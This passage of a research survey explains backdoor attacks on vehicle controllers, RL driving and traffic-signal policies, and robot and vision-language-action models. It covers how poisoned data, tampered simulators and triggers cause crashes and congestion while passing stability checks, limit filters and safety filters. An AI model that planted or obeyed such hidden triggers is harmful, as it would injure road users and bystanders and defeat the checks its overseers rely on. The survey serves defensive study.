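peak gain = 1 / (2ζ√(1 − ζ²))

With a damping ratio of 0.5, the peak gain is about 1.15, so the response is only slightly larger than the input. Cutting the damping ratio to 0.05 raises the peak gain to about 10. If the distance between two cars followed this model, an input that oscillated by 2 m would make the distance vary by 2.3 m at the higher damping ratio and by 20 m at the lower one, which would cause a crash if the gap were 15 m.

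A test with slow inputs would hardly distinguish these two systems. At a tenth of the natural frequency, their gains are 1.005 and 1.010. Only an input near the natural frequency exposes the difference, and it has to continue for a while because, with a damping ratio of 0.05, the oscillation takes about three cycles to reach 63% of its full size.

Resonance also damages ordinary machines. LibreTexts gives the example of a car on a dirt road with regular ridges. If the ridges shake the tyres and suspension at their resonant frequency, the vibration can break parts of the car.

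### BADControl

*BADControl*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, uses this kind of amplification as a backdoor. Its experiments cover two types of classical controller, not reinforcement learning. The PID controller has three adjustable numbers. The linear–quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies each measured error by a fixed number and adds the results. Designers choose the LQR's numbers to keep a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort small.

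Designers often calculate a controller's parameters from recordings of how a vehicle responds to commands. Burbano and colleagues altered some of these recordings so that the designer's own method produced a controller with a high peak gain at one frequency. A disturbance at that frequency is the trigger. The controller runs the same short formula whether or not the trigger is present. Ordinary driving produces little disturbance at that frequency, so the car follows safely.

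The cruise-control experiment used three cars in the CARLA simulator. The attacker drove the lead car, speeding up and slowing down. The second car, which had an uncompromised cruise control, copied these changes, and the compromised car followed third. Burbano and colleagues ran 140 simulations with speeds of 72 to 104 km/h and following distances of 15 m and 20 m. They counted an attack as successful when the third car hit the second, so their success rates are crash rates.

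| Controller | Clean | Backdoor, milder manoeuvres | Backdoor, stronger manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| LQR | 0% | 78% | 100% |

In one of the crashes, the cars had been travelling at 72 km/h. When the cars in front sped up, the compromised car kept braking for a moment. By the time it was catching up, they were slowing down again, but it accelerated to 100 km/h. It braked too late and hit the second car with a speed difference of about 19 km/h. The attacker's car was not involved in the collision and could have driven on.

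In the cruise-control task, the compromised PID controller had a peak gain of about 1.5 (3.3 decibels) and the LQR controller about 5.2 (14.3 decibels). It took less disturbance to cause a crash with the higher-gain LQR controller, which fits the theory.

In the lane-keeping experiment, patches on the road disturbed the car's estimate of its position in the lane. The car with the compromised PID controller crossed the lane line by 62% of its width, and the one with the compromised LQR controller by 43%. For a car 2.09 m wide, that is about 1.3 m and 0.9 m. Whether a car that strayed this far would hit anything depends on the traffic in the next lane. The clean cars did not cross the line, partly because of how Burbano and colleagues designed the test. They first found the weakest disturbance that made a clean car touch the line, then applied the same disturbance to the compromised one. The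 comparison shows how much the backdoor added, but a stronger attack might push a clean car out of its lane too.

An inexact trigger still worked. Moderate random error in the attacker's driving did not reduce the number of cruise-control crashes, and larger error reduced it to about 60% of the original number. A car could trigger the backdoor as long as enough of its motion was at the right frequency.

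Burbano and colleagues also ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles, for more than 15 hours on each controller. The paper's abstract reports one crash in 30 trials, but the detailed results describe 30 runs for each controller, with one crash for PID and none for LQR. At every step, Acero chose the action that most reduced the time to collision. The successful attack first has to let that time increase, so Acero kept screening out the moves that would have led to a crash. A program that planned several steps ahead might have found more crashes.

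The last experiment used two small robot cars in a laboratory. They travelled at 1 m/s, with following distances of 0.7 m to 1.5 m, and the attacker drove directly in front of the compromised car. The mildest of three manoeuvres caused a crash in 50% of runs, and the two stronger ones in 100%. A clean controller never crashed. The experiment tested whether the trigger works on real machines, but the number of runs was small. It did not test whether an attacker could install the compromised controller, because the team did that itself.

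### Why a stable controller was still unsafe

Control engineers normally check that a closed loop is stable, which in a simple linear model means that the system settles again after a disturbance ends. Burbano and colleagues made sure their compromised controllers passed this check, because a designer would reject an unstable one.

But stability does not limit how far the system moves while the disturbance continues. Both of the second-order systems above are stable and come to rest after a single push, but the one with a damping ratio of 0.5 loses about 97% of its swing in each cycle, while the one with a damping ratio of 0.05 loses about 27%. A car that would return to the correct distance after a minute is still dangerous if it hits another car first.

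The linear model also leaves out collisions, so a distance in the equations can become negative and then recover. To tell whether the cars will touch, a designer therefore has to compare the largest possible swing in distance with the available gap. For a classical controller, the peak gain makes that swing fairly easy to calculate, and Burbano and colleagues propose two methods of tuning controllers to keep the gain low.

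A policy trained by reinforcement learning could have the same weakness, though *BADControl* does not show this. Such a policy is also part of a closed loop and could leave the machine poorly damped at some frequency. This would be harder to check for, because a neural network's response can change with the size of the disturbance and the state of the machine, so a single peak gain may not describe it.

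### Wear and drift

Some damage builds up while every individual reading looks normal. Suppose a compressor can survive 100,000 starts. At 20 starts a day, it should last almost 14 years, but a compromised policy that started it every ten minutes would use up those starts in less than two. The room could stay at the right temperature throughout, and each start would look like any other, so an operator would notice the problem only by counting the starts. Repeated stress also helped to wear out centrifuges in Iran when the Stuxnet malware attacked them.

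*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) describes this kind of build-up mathematically. Its example is a machine with a cooling system and a variable that records accumulated stress. The machine becomes unsafe when the stress reaches 5. In one attack, the machine can become unsafe no sooner than four time steps after the step the attacker targets, so someone who examined only the last command before the failure would miss the cause.

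A related problem is drift, where a series of small changes uses up the safety margin without wearing anything out. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) studied attacks that operators detect too late to recover from. In one of their examples, two factory robots take turns entering a kiln. An attacker speeds up one robot slightly several times, always within the permitted range, which shortens the time between their visits. By the time the alarm sounds, slowing the robot gradually no longer prevents a collision, and an emergency stop could make it drop the object it is carrying.

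A water tank gives a numerical example. The tank can hold 100 units, and an alarm sounds at 90. In normal operation, the level peaks about 5 units below the top and then falls, so the alarm seems early enough. Under attack, the level rises faster than usual and has reached 96 before the correction begins. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, during which the level rises by 1.5 units per second:

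96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5

The tank overflows, although the alarm worked and the operator responded correctly.

Sometimes the correction creates the danger. In a model chemical plant, the operator responds to an overheated reactor by increasing the cooling and sending excess gas to a scrubber, which neutralises it. If the attacker has already put the plant under enough strain, the scrubber cannot handle the extra gas, and the plant may release toxic gas.

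Abbas and colleagues built a program to search for attacks that are detected too late for the system to recover. They tried it on three industrial test systems: a miniature factory, a water treatment system and a chemical plant. The last two used simulated physical processes. In 392 (76%) of the 517 attack scenarios they evaluated, it was already too late to recover when the alarm sounded. The planned correction could not restore safe operation in 222 of these, and it caused another violation in the other 170. Better detection alone did not solve the problem. Of the attacks that one advanced detector caught, 72% were already unrecoverable, and for a second detector the figure was 80%.

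The 76% figure does not describe attacks in general, because the program searched for this type of attack. Recovery was no longer possible in only 7% of the attacks generated by one earlier tool and 8% of those generated by another. The three test systems also had no independent emergency shutdown, which might have prevented some of the damage. However, the program found one serious case in a working fertiliser plant, which the plant's engineers confirmed.

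Abbas and colleagues assumed that the attackers, who changed values in a controller over a network, would lose access once the alarm sounded. A policy with a backdoor could use up a safety margin in the same way, one permitted command at a time. But cutting off network access would not stop it, because the harmful commands would come from the controller itself. They could continue until the trigger disappeared or someone removed the policy from control.

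## Road vehicles and traffic

A backdoor in a car's controller can make the car hit another one. It can also start a traffic jam by making the car brake for no reason, because the drivers behind it then have to brake too. The jam can delay people who never come near the car.

### How one car's braking becomes a jam

Traffic on a busy road often stops and starts with no accident or roadworks ahead. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Sugiyama and colleagues spaced drivers evenly around a circular track and asked them all to keep the same constant speed. Small differences in speed soon grew into waves of stopping and starting.

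Traffic slows in waves because drivers take time to react. When the car in front slows down, the driver behind keeps going at the old speed for a moment and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, that driver has to slow down more than the car in front did, so the next driver faces a bigger change. The wave travels backwards along the road while the cars in it move forwards.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose that each driver chooses a speed v to suit the gap s to the car in front, but only after a reaction time τ:

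v(t + τ) = (s(t) − s₀) / T

Here s₀ is the gap that the driver leaves when stationary, and T is the time gap that the driver adds when moving. Wang and colleagues use the same relation, without the delay, for steady traffic. If the speed of the car in front rises and falls with angular frequency ω (2π divided by the length of one cycle), the follower's speed swings by a multiple of that amount:

gain = 1 / √(1 − 2ωT sin(ωτ) + ω²T²)

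For slow swings, drivers make the wave bigger (a gain above 1) whenever their time gap T is less than twice their reaction time τ.

If drivers have a reaction time of 1 second and a swing lasts 10 seconds, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives a gain of 1.13. After 20 drivers, a swing of 0.3 m/s has grown to about 3.6 m/s, which almost stops traffic that was moving at 4 m/s. With a time gap of 2.5 seconds, the gain is 0.79, and the swing shrinks to less than a tenth of its size after ten drivers. Real drivers differ, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

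A few well-controlled cars can damp stop-and-go waves, but their influence on the traffic behind them also means they can disrupt it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes using a small share of RL-controlled cars to save energy in simulated motorway traffic. In November 2022, Jang and colleagues ran RL-based controllers on 100 cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes this as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

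### One compromised car on a ring road

Wang and colleagues tested this in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a single-lane ring 230 m long. An RL policy drove one of the 21 cars, and the other 20 followed a standard model of human driving. The policy's reward was higher when all the cars drove close to a desired speed and when their speeds changed little between steps. A clean policy removed the waves in about 50 seconds and left the cars moving steadily at about 3.8 m/s (14 km/h), about 5 m apart.

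The attacker in this study supplies a tampered policy and later drives directly in front of the compromised car. The trigger is a specific traffic situation that the attacker can create by changing speed. Wang and colleagues gave the policy one of two harmful behaviours.

In the congestion attack, the compromised car braked at 2.1 m/s² when a clean policy would have sped up very slightly. About five seconds later it accelerated again. About 20 seconds after that, stop-and-go waves had returned and some cars had stopped completely. The researchers judged the attack by whether the waves returned and gave no success rate.

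In the crash attack, the compromised car accelerated when it should have braked and ran into the attacker's car one second later. Wang and colleagues call this an insurance attack, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. The attack caused a collision in all 20 runs, each with a different starting arrangement of cars. In the same situation, a clean policy braked at almost 3 m/s² and avoided the crash.

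Without the trigger, the compromised policy was hard to tell from the clean one. In the ring test, its total reward averaged 468.2, against 469.2 for the clean policy, a loss of 0.2%. The largest loss in any experiment was 1%.

Even the attack aimed at a single car disrupted traffic for everyone. The crash was minor, and the speeds in one run imply a closing speed of about 9 km/h. But both cars then stopped, and since nobody could pass them, the whole ring came to a halt. In a second version with two lanes, the crash blocked one lane and stop-and-go waves appeared in the other.

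Wang and colleagues do not describe any emergency braking or other safety layer on the compromised car. In the same run, a separate braking system that took control half a second after the trigger would have needed to slow the car at only about 2 m/s² to prevent the collision. If it had taken control at 0.8 seconds, it would have needed more than 5 m/s². A good automatic system could brake in time, but a human driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds could not.

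An emergency brake would not stop the congestion attack, because the compromised car is in no danger of hitting anything. A limit on command size would not help either, because the braking and acceleration in both attacks were well within the limits that OpenPilot's hardware check allows.

The ring exaggerates the disruption in one way, because a wave that leaves the compromised car travels around the track and comes back to it. On an open road, the wave would move away and might die out where traffic is lighter. Its movement away from the car also helps the attacker because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the jam forms far from the car that caused it, so the source is difficult to find.

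### When other cars are the trigger

The ring-road policy reacted to a traffic situation at a single moment. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) instead used a nearby car's movements over a few steps as the trigger. To activate it, the attacker only needs to drive a car near the victim and does not need access to the victim's electronics.

The experiments used a modified version of the simulator highway-env to simulate a four-lane highway, a two-way road on which the car has to overtake, and a roundabout. The policy chose among five commands (turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up and slow down), and a lower-level controller turned each one into steering and throttle. An attack counted as successful only if the car crashed within a set time after the trigger, regardless of the policy's commands. The success rate was 100% on the highway and the two-way road and 98.5% at the roundabout.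 The average time from trigger to crash was between 1.8 and 4.4 seconds.

In the roundabout setting, even the clean policy crashed in 20% of ordinary runs, compared with 4% in each of the other two settings. The backdoor still made a large difference there, but the clean policy was already too unsafe to use on a road.

Yu and Liu also planted the backdoor in two simpler policies. One had no memory of earlier observations, and its attack success rate was between 0% and 5% on the highway and the two-way road and 31% at the roundabout. The other had memory but no mechanism for focusing on the most important cars, and its rate ranged from 33% to 79%. The policy with both abilities drove best overall and was the easiest to compromise. A policy has to track how other cars move over time to drive well, and recognising this kind of trigger requires the same ability. If a developer took away the memory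 to remove the weakness, the car would drive worse.

The simulated car that Yu and Liu describe had no separate emergency brake. A human supervisor would have little chance to intervene in the short time before a crash, but an automatic brake could prevent some of the collisions.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, altered recorded driving data to make policies trained on it turn left or brake suddenly when two other cars moved in a coordinated pattern. Their attacker can change only this data, as a dishonest data-labelling company might. The policies set the steering and throttle directly in the simulator MetaDrive, and the paper describes no separate system that could overrule them.

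The team measured how often the car failed to complete its trip, which includes stopping in the road and staying there as well as crashing. Some of the agents failed often without any trigger, so the increase with the trigger matters more than the final percentage. The table shows the share of trips that each compromised agent failed to complete on the easiest and hardest maps.

| Agent | Easy map, no trigger | Easy map, trigger | Hard map, no trigger | Hard map, trigger |
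|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 33% | 90% | 35% | 31% |
| BCQ | 0% | 69% | 37% | 78% |
| Coptidice | 0% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| BC-safe | 35% | 92% | 36% | 71% |
| CDT | 15% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

BC simply imitates recorded driving. The trigger did not raise its failure rate on the hard map, so by this measure the attack did not work there. The attack worked every time against Coptidice, which had previously been among the best drivers.

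The last two agents, BC-safe and CDT, came from safe reinforcement learning. BC-safe imitates only recordings with a low safety cost, a filter meant to keep dangerous examples out of training. The poisoned recordings passed it because they were short and had accumulated little cost. CDT resisted the attack somewhat better, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because it picks its actions partly at random, so it sometimes misses the target action. However, it earned less reward than Coptidice in normal driving.

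One defence applied during training, smoothing out abrupt changes in the recorded actions, cut the failure rate for sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31% but left the rate for the left turn at 100%. Another, which limits the influence of unusual training examples, did not reduce the failure rate for either action.

### Backdoors that go off by accident

If the trigger is something other road users do, it can happen without an attacker. Chen and colleagues looked for their three trigger patterns in recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. The patterns made up between 0.065% and 0.13% of passing manoeuvres, which the researchers took as evidence that accidental activation would be rare.

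One car on one journey is unlikely to meet the most common pattern by chance. But a car that other vehicles pass 1,000 times has about a 73% chance of meeting it at least once, if the passes are independent, and a fleet of thousands of cars would meet it every day. The estimate is rough, because the search only approximated the patterns and a match in the recordings would not always activate the backdoor. But such a backdoor in a large fleet would probably hurt people before the attacker did anything. Investigators would also have a series of similar failures to study, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a much rarer trigger.

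Imprecise backdoors can also cause failures when the trigger itself is absent. In an early version of the attack, movements that resembled the trigger made the car fail in 78% to 100% of cases. A refined version reduced the rate to around 10% on the medium and hard maps.

*BadDreamer* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a different kind of driving system. It attacks a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next on the road. A separate module uses that prediction to plan the car's path. The trigger is a road user with a particular appearance. The attack had an end-to-end success rate of 86.2%, but two look-alikes also set it off in 24.6% and 31.4% of cases. The attack could therefore endanger an ordinary rider who happens to look like the trigger.

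### Traffic signals

RL can also control the traffic lights at a junction. The policy takes in how many vehicles are waiting on each road and decides which roads get a green light, usually to reduce everyone's waiting time. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes a policy that does this until a vehicle drives in a particular way. From then on, the policy optimizes only the waiting time of the attacker's vehicle. The attack had a negligible effect on normal operation.

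The first harm is unfair priority: one driver gets a green light and the others wait. How much they lose depends on how long the red light lasts. If vehicles arrive at a steady rate λ, leave at rate μ once the light is green, and the queue clears before the next red, the total waiting time caused by a red light of length r is

delay = λr² / (2(1 − λ/μ))

Total delay grows with the square of the red time r, so doubling the red light quadruples the delay. With one arrival every 5 seconds and one departure every 2 seconds, a 30-second red light causes 150 vehicle-seconds of waiting and a 60-second one causes 600. At 7 m per vehicle, the queue reaches back 70 m in the first case and 140 m in the second. If the previous junction is 100 m away, the longer queue blocks it, and drivers who were not going through the compromised junction also have to wait.

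At many real junctions, separate hardware would stop the same backdoor from causing a crash by giving crossing roads a green light at the same time. This hardware, called a conflict monitor, sits in the roadside cabinet and checks the electrical signals going to the lamps. If it detects green lights for two streams that would collide, or a yellow light that is too short, it overrides the signal controller and sets the lights flashing. Drivers then have to proceed with caution, which is slow but much safer than two greens. Many RL designs also choose only from a list of permitted light combinations, so the policy cannot command a conflicting green.

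The monitor detects dangerous combinations of lights but does not check whether the timing is fair. A policy that kept a busy road waiting while an empty one had a green light would pass every check. Limiting how long a light can stay green would reduce the delay at each change of the lights, but the policy could still repeatedly favour the same vehicle. Some danger would also remain, because an ambulance might be stuck in the queue, and drivers who have waited too long may start to ignore the red light.

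The same type of compromise that makes a car collide mostly causes delay at a protected junction. It could also cause collisions at a junction that has no working monitor and a policy that can switch each lamp separately.

### Fleets that share one policy

A manufacturer normally installs the same driving software in many cars, so if the shared policy has a backdoor, every one of those cars has it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once for one shared reason, such as identical software.

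With triggers like those of Yu and Liu or Chen and colleagues, the attacker needs at least one vehicle near each victim, so the cars would not all crash at once, and the number of crashes would depend on how many cars the attacker can reach. Congestion spreads more easily, because a single compromised car on a crowded road can slow down many others that have no backdoor. A trigger that many cars could observe at the same time would be far more dangerous, because emergency services could no longer deal with the failures one by one.

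Waymo's driverless taxis have shown a weakness shared across a real fleet, though no tampering was involved. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety because workers and equipment were present.

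Waymo then stopped freeway rides outside California too, although the order did not require it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued. The news reports describe what the cars did but not the fault in their software. Still, three cars made the same mistake at one closure, which suggests a shared cause. Unlike one human driver's misreading of a row of cones, a shared fault would be a reason to stop cars in other cities as well.

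The halt was also the second of the year in California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV had imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars entered construction zones again.

All this happened to a fleet that, according to Waymo's own analyses, is involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that comparison averages over every situation the cars encounter, and active freeway closures are a very small share of those.

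Waymo and the DMV knew which situation to avoid, so they could keep the cars off freeways and let them continue elsewhere. If a backdoor caused an unexplained crash, the operator might not know what the trigger was or where it could appear next. The only safe response might be to stop every car that runs the same policy, which would itself strand passengers and leave whole cities without the service.

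## Robots that share space with people

Most of the driving experiments took place in simulators, without problems such as noisy cameras or slipping wheels. Small robots provide a harder test because researchers can run compromised policies on real hardware without much danger. Backdoors still worked in several of these tests, but some attacks lost most of their effectiveness outside simulation.

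### A tampered simulator

Daze is the attack that made one robot drive into another at Northeastern University. Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker is a dishonest simulator developer who has no access to the rewards and does not know what task the customer's robot will do.

Daze relies on something that nearly all tasks have in common, which is that acting at random goes badly. Let Q(s, a) be the return that an agent earns on average after taking action a in state s. Then

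max Q(s, a) ≥ average Q(s, a)

where both sides range over all possible actions. The two are equal only if every action is equally good. The tampered simulator turns this gap into a penalty. If the trigger appears in training and the agent chooses the target action, the task continues as if nothing had happened. If the agent chooses anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for a while, and the agent loses reward under whatever formula the customer has written.

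The agent therefore learns that ignoring the trigger reduces its reward, while obeying it does not. A heavy penalty for collisions would not help the customer, because the target action, which would crash a real robot, never causes a crash in training. The penalty might even strengthen the backdoor by further reducing the reward for random movements. Rathbun and colleagues proved optimality theorems for Daze like those for SleeperNets, so better training again strengthens the backdoor. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of the best strategy.

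The team tested Daze on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Its success rate was 92.4% in Half Cheetah, 94.1% in Hopper and 98.5% in Reacher. The target action made the simulated robots fall over or stop moving. The team also adapted two older attacks to continuous commands, and both did much worse. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 20% to 66%, and that of SleeperNets never exceeded 7.5%.

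All these percentages come from simulation. In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an artificial signal fed directly into the agent's observations, so no camera had to recognise it. In two further simulated tasks, which used depth-camera images, Daze succeeded in 92.3% and 93.2% of cases.

The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations. In the intersection crash, the TurtleBot2 robot had already begun to stop when the trigger came into view and made it drive on. In the second task, a wheeled Fetch robot with an arm had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. It moved slowly and kept the ball balanced when the trigger was absent, but with the trigger it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

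Speed recordings confirm that the robots' behaviour changed, but they cover only two runs for each robot, and Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate for the real machines. They also built the real test areas to match the simulated ones, with flat walls to hide the background. The demonstrations show that a backdoor from a tampered simulator can cause a real crash, but how often it would do so in a busy restaurant is unknown.

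### Sensors the attacker cannot influence

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, a study from January 2026, measured attack success rates on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and its policy used a camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction. The attacker could place a printed trigger in view of the camera but could not influence the LiDAR. An attack succeeded if the robot made the movement the attacker had chosen (turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle).

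The researchers trained the policies with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. They compared three older attacks with their own, called DGBA.

| Attack | PPO: attack success | PPO: normal trips completed | TRPO: attack success | TRPO: normal trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
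| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

The paper does not report how many trials these percentages are based on, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between SleeperNets and DGBA is large enough to take seriously.

A sensor the attacker has not tampered with weakens a trigger because the policy's command depends on everything it observes. Suppose a policy adds up points for and against turning right, and turns if the total is above zero. The trigger adds 3 points. If the LiDAR shows open space on the right, it subtracts 1 point and the robot turns, but if it shows a wall, it subtracts 5 points and the robot does not turn. The same printed trigger therefore works in one place and fails a metre further on, and in this example it fails where the turn would cause a collision.

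DGBA deals with this by training the policy on many versions of the trigger, so that the response depends less on any one combination of readings. With a single fixed version, the success rate with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. But varied triggers also help with the changes that distance, angle and light cause in a real camera image. The researchers did not repeat the test without the LiDAR, so their results do not show how much of the protection came from the LiDAR.

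High scores in simulation did not reliably predict which attack would work on the TurtleBot3. SleeperNets had a perfect score in its original simulated tests but the lowest score on the robot. Some of that drop may be due to the type of commands rather than the hardware. The original tests mostly used agents that chose from a short list of commands, whereas the TurtleBot3 policy sets continuous speeds, and SleeperNets also did badly with continuous commands in MuJoCo. Simulated scores for the same policies would have separated the two explanations, but the TurtleBot3 paper does not report any.

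### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and produces a robot's movements. Many of these models learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, describe the usual method, called behaviour cloning. The model studies recorded demonstrations, often of a person steering the robot, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

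loss = −E[log p(a | I, T, s)]

Here I is the camera image, T is the instruction, s is the position of the robot's joints and a is the movement in the recording. The loss is small when the model gives that movement a high probability.

This formula contains no reward, so an attacker cannot penalize the model for ignoring the trigger, and the optimality theorems for SleeperNets and Daze do not apply. The attacker can add demonstrations in which the trigger is present and the movement is wrong, and the model learns to copy them along with the rest. After training, the model runs in a closed loop like any other policy, and the motors respond to it the same way however it was trained.

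Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested two such backdoors on a real seven-joint Franka arm in 200 trials. TabVLA, an older attack, makes the gripper open, and in one example the arm dropped food halfway through carrying it. The attack succeeded in 20% of real trials, compared with about 94% on the same model in simulation.

The team's own attack, BackdoorVLA, is designed to make the arm complete a whole task chosen by the attacker, such as putting the food in a rubbish bin. This is harder because the arm has to find, grip and carry the object, then release it in the right place. BackdoorVLA succeeded in 50% of real-world trials, about the same as its 48% average in simulation. Without the trigger, the compromised model completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks.

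Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, found a similar pattern on a PiPER arm with six joints. For each of four tasks, they poisoned two of about 200 demonstrations. The attack was meant to make the arm ignore its instruction and put a particular cup on a plate when the trigger was present. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%), but it failed to carry out its instruction in 72 (90%), so the attack often disrupted the work without achieving the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the compromised arm completed its task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean arm.

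In both studies, the arm completed the attacker's task almost as often as its ordinary tasks. The arm's lack of skill may therefore have limited the attack as much as any weakness in the trigger did. If so, a more skilful robot would also carry out the attacker's task more reliably.

Guo and colleagues used the starting position of the arm's joints as the trigger, so the attack does not depend on the camera. They assume that a dishonest maintenance technician could set this position. They ran 100 trials of each of five tasks on an SO-101, a low-cost arm with 3D-printed parts, and counted an attack as successful if the arm failed its task. The success rate was between 89.5% and 98.3% across five types of model, compared with 36% to 76% for two older attacks that relied on visible objects.

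The table compares simulated and real results for the same type of model. The SO-101 figures are averages over its tasks with a VLA model called π0.

| Attack | Real arm | What counted as success | Simulation | Real arm result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA | Franka | Arm becomes inactive | 94% | 20% |
| BackdoorVLA | Franka | Attacker's task completed | 48% | 50% |
| Cup-to-plate attack | PiPER | Attacker's task completed | 80% | 58% |
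| TrojanRobot | SO-101 | Instructed task failed | 86% | 66% |
| BadVLA | SO-101 | Instructed task failed | 86% | 72% |
| Starting-position attack | SO-101 | Instructed task failed | 86% | 95% |

The simulated and real tasks were not identical, so the differences between rows are not due to hardware alone. Still, no fixed reduction converts the simulated scores into the real ones. The starting-position attack did better on the real arm, probably because a joint sensor reads much the same in any light, while an object's appearance changes with the lighting. This fits the TurtleBot3 result, since a trigger is most reliable when the attacker controls a reading that varies little.

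### Industrial arms

Franka, PiPER and SO-101 arms are used mostly for research. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. The arms' policies learned from demonstrations to sort screws by colour and collect parts from a table. The backdoor trigger made the arm drop an item while lifting it.

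Each combination of arm and task had ten trials with the trigger and ten without. With the trigger, the attack worked in 8 to 10 trials per combination, and in 36 of 40 overall. Without it, the compromised policies completed the task in 37 of 40 trials. The samples are small, but they show the same backdoor working on two different arms.

An industrial arm has limits on the position, speed and torque of its joints, and it may stop if a command exceeds them. Opening the gripper too early can cause harm without exceeding any of these limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety filters based on such limits can therefore accept the harmful movement. They give the example of a robot that smoothly inserts a battery the wrong way round. The movement is physically normal, but the battery causes harm later.

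Further training on clean demonstrations did not remove the backdoor. In the sorting task, the attack still worked in three or four of five trials afterward. In simulation, Huang and colleagues found that 5,000 steps of clean training reduced the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%. A company that adapts a purchased model to its own factory may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

### A legged robot that walks towards people

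*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, September 2026) extended the idea to a walking robot. The experiments used only a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A vision-language model chose where the robot should go, using a map, a list of objects the robot had seen and readings from its feet. Separate software then planned the route and moved the legs. The trigger was the feel of a particular kind of ground, and the target action was to walk towards a person, represented by a blue cylinder.

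The difficulty for the attacker is that ordinary walking also produces odd foot readings, for example when the robot bumps into a wall or stops suddenly. The team tested the model on 240 recorded situations:

| Situation | Cases | Model chose to approach the "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 80 | 1 |
| Bumps and other misleading contact | 80 | 6 |
| Trigger present | 80 | 61 |

The 61 cases give an attack success rate of 76%. This rate counts decisions in single situations and does not measure whether the robot reached anyone. In some separate simulated runs, the robot turned and walked towards the cylinder, but the team did not calculate a success rate for those runs. Tests on a real Go1 are still to come.

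As with the driving backdoors, false alarms could cause harm without an attacker. If each misleading contact had a 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, independently of the others, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of ten such contacts would activate it. A robot in a crowded building could bump into ten things in a day.

No type of sensor is inherently safe from attackers. The TurtleBot3 study assumed that an attacker could not influence the LiDAR, which was reasonable for its setting, but an attacker could influence the legged robot's foot sensors by changing the floor.

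### How badly a robot could hurt someone

None of these studies injured anyone, and most of the robots were small. The TurtleBot3 weighs about 1 kg, and its software limited it to 0.22 m/s, so its kinetic energy (½mv²) was at most about 0.024 joules. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact between people and machines, gives a limit of 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest class of impact. If all the TurtleBot3's energy went into the smallest contact area the draft considers, 0.8 cm², the impact would deliver about 0.03 joules per square centimetre, a sixth of the limit.

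The Fetch robot is the main exception. It weighs about 113 kg and can drive at 1 m/s, which gives it about 57 joules of kinetic energy. The same wrong turn that caused a dropped ball in the laboratory could knock down a person standing next to the robot.

When a robot that works near people without a fence touches someone with its body, tool or workpiece, the force and pressure must stay below limits based on the human body, according to DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. It divides the body into 29 parts and sets the maximum at the onset of pain, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute. Contact above a limit therefore hurts but does not necessarily injure. Impacts to the head and neck are not allowed at all, also according to the slides.

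A simple model shows how mass and speed affect the force. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k, and let the energy of the collision compress it:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so F = v√(μk)

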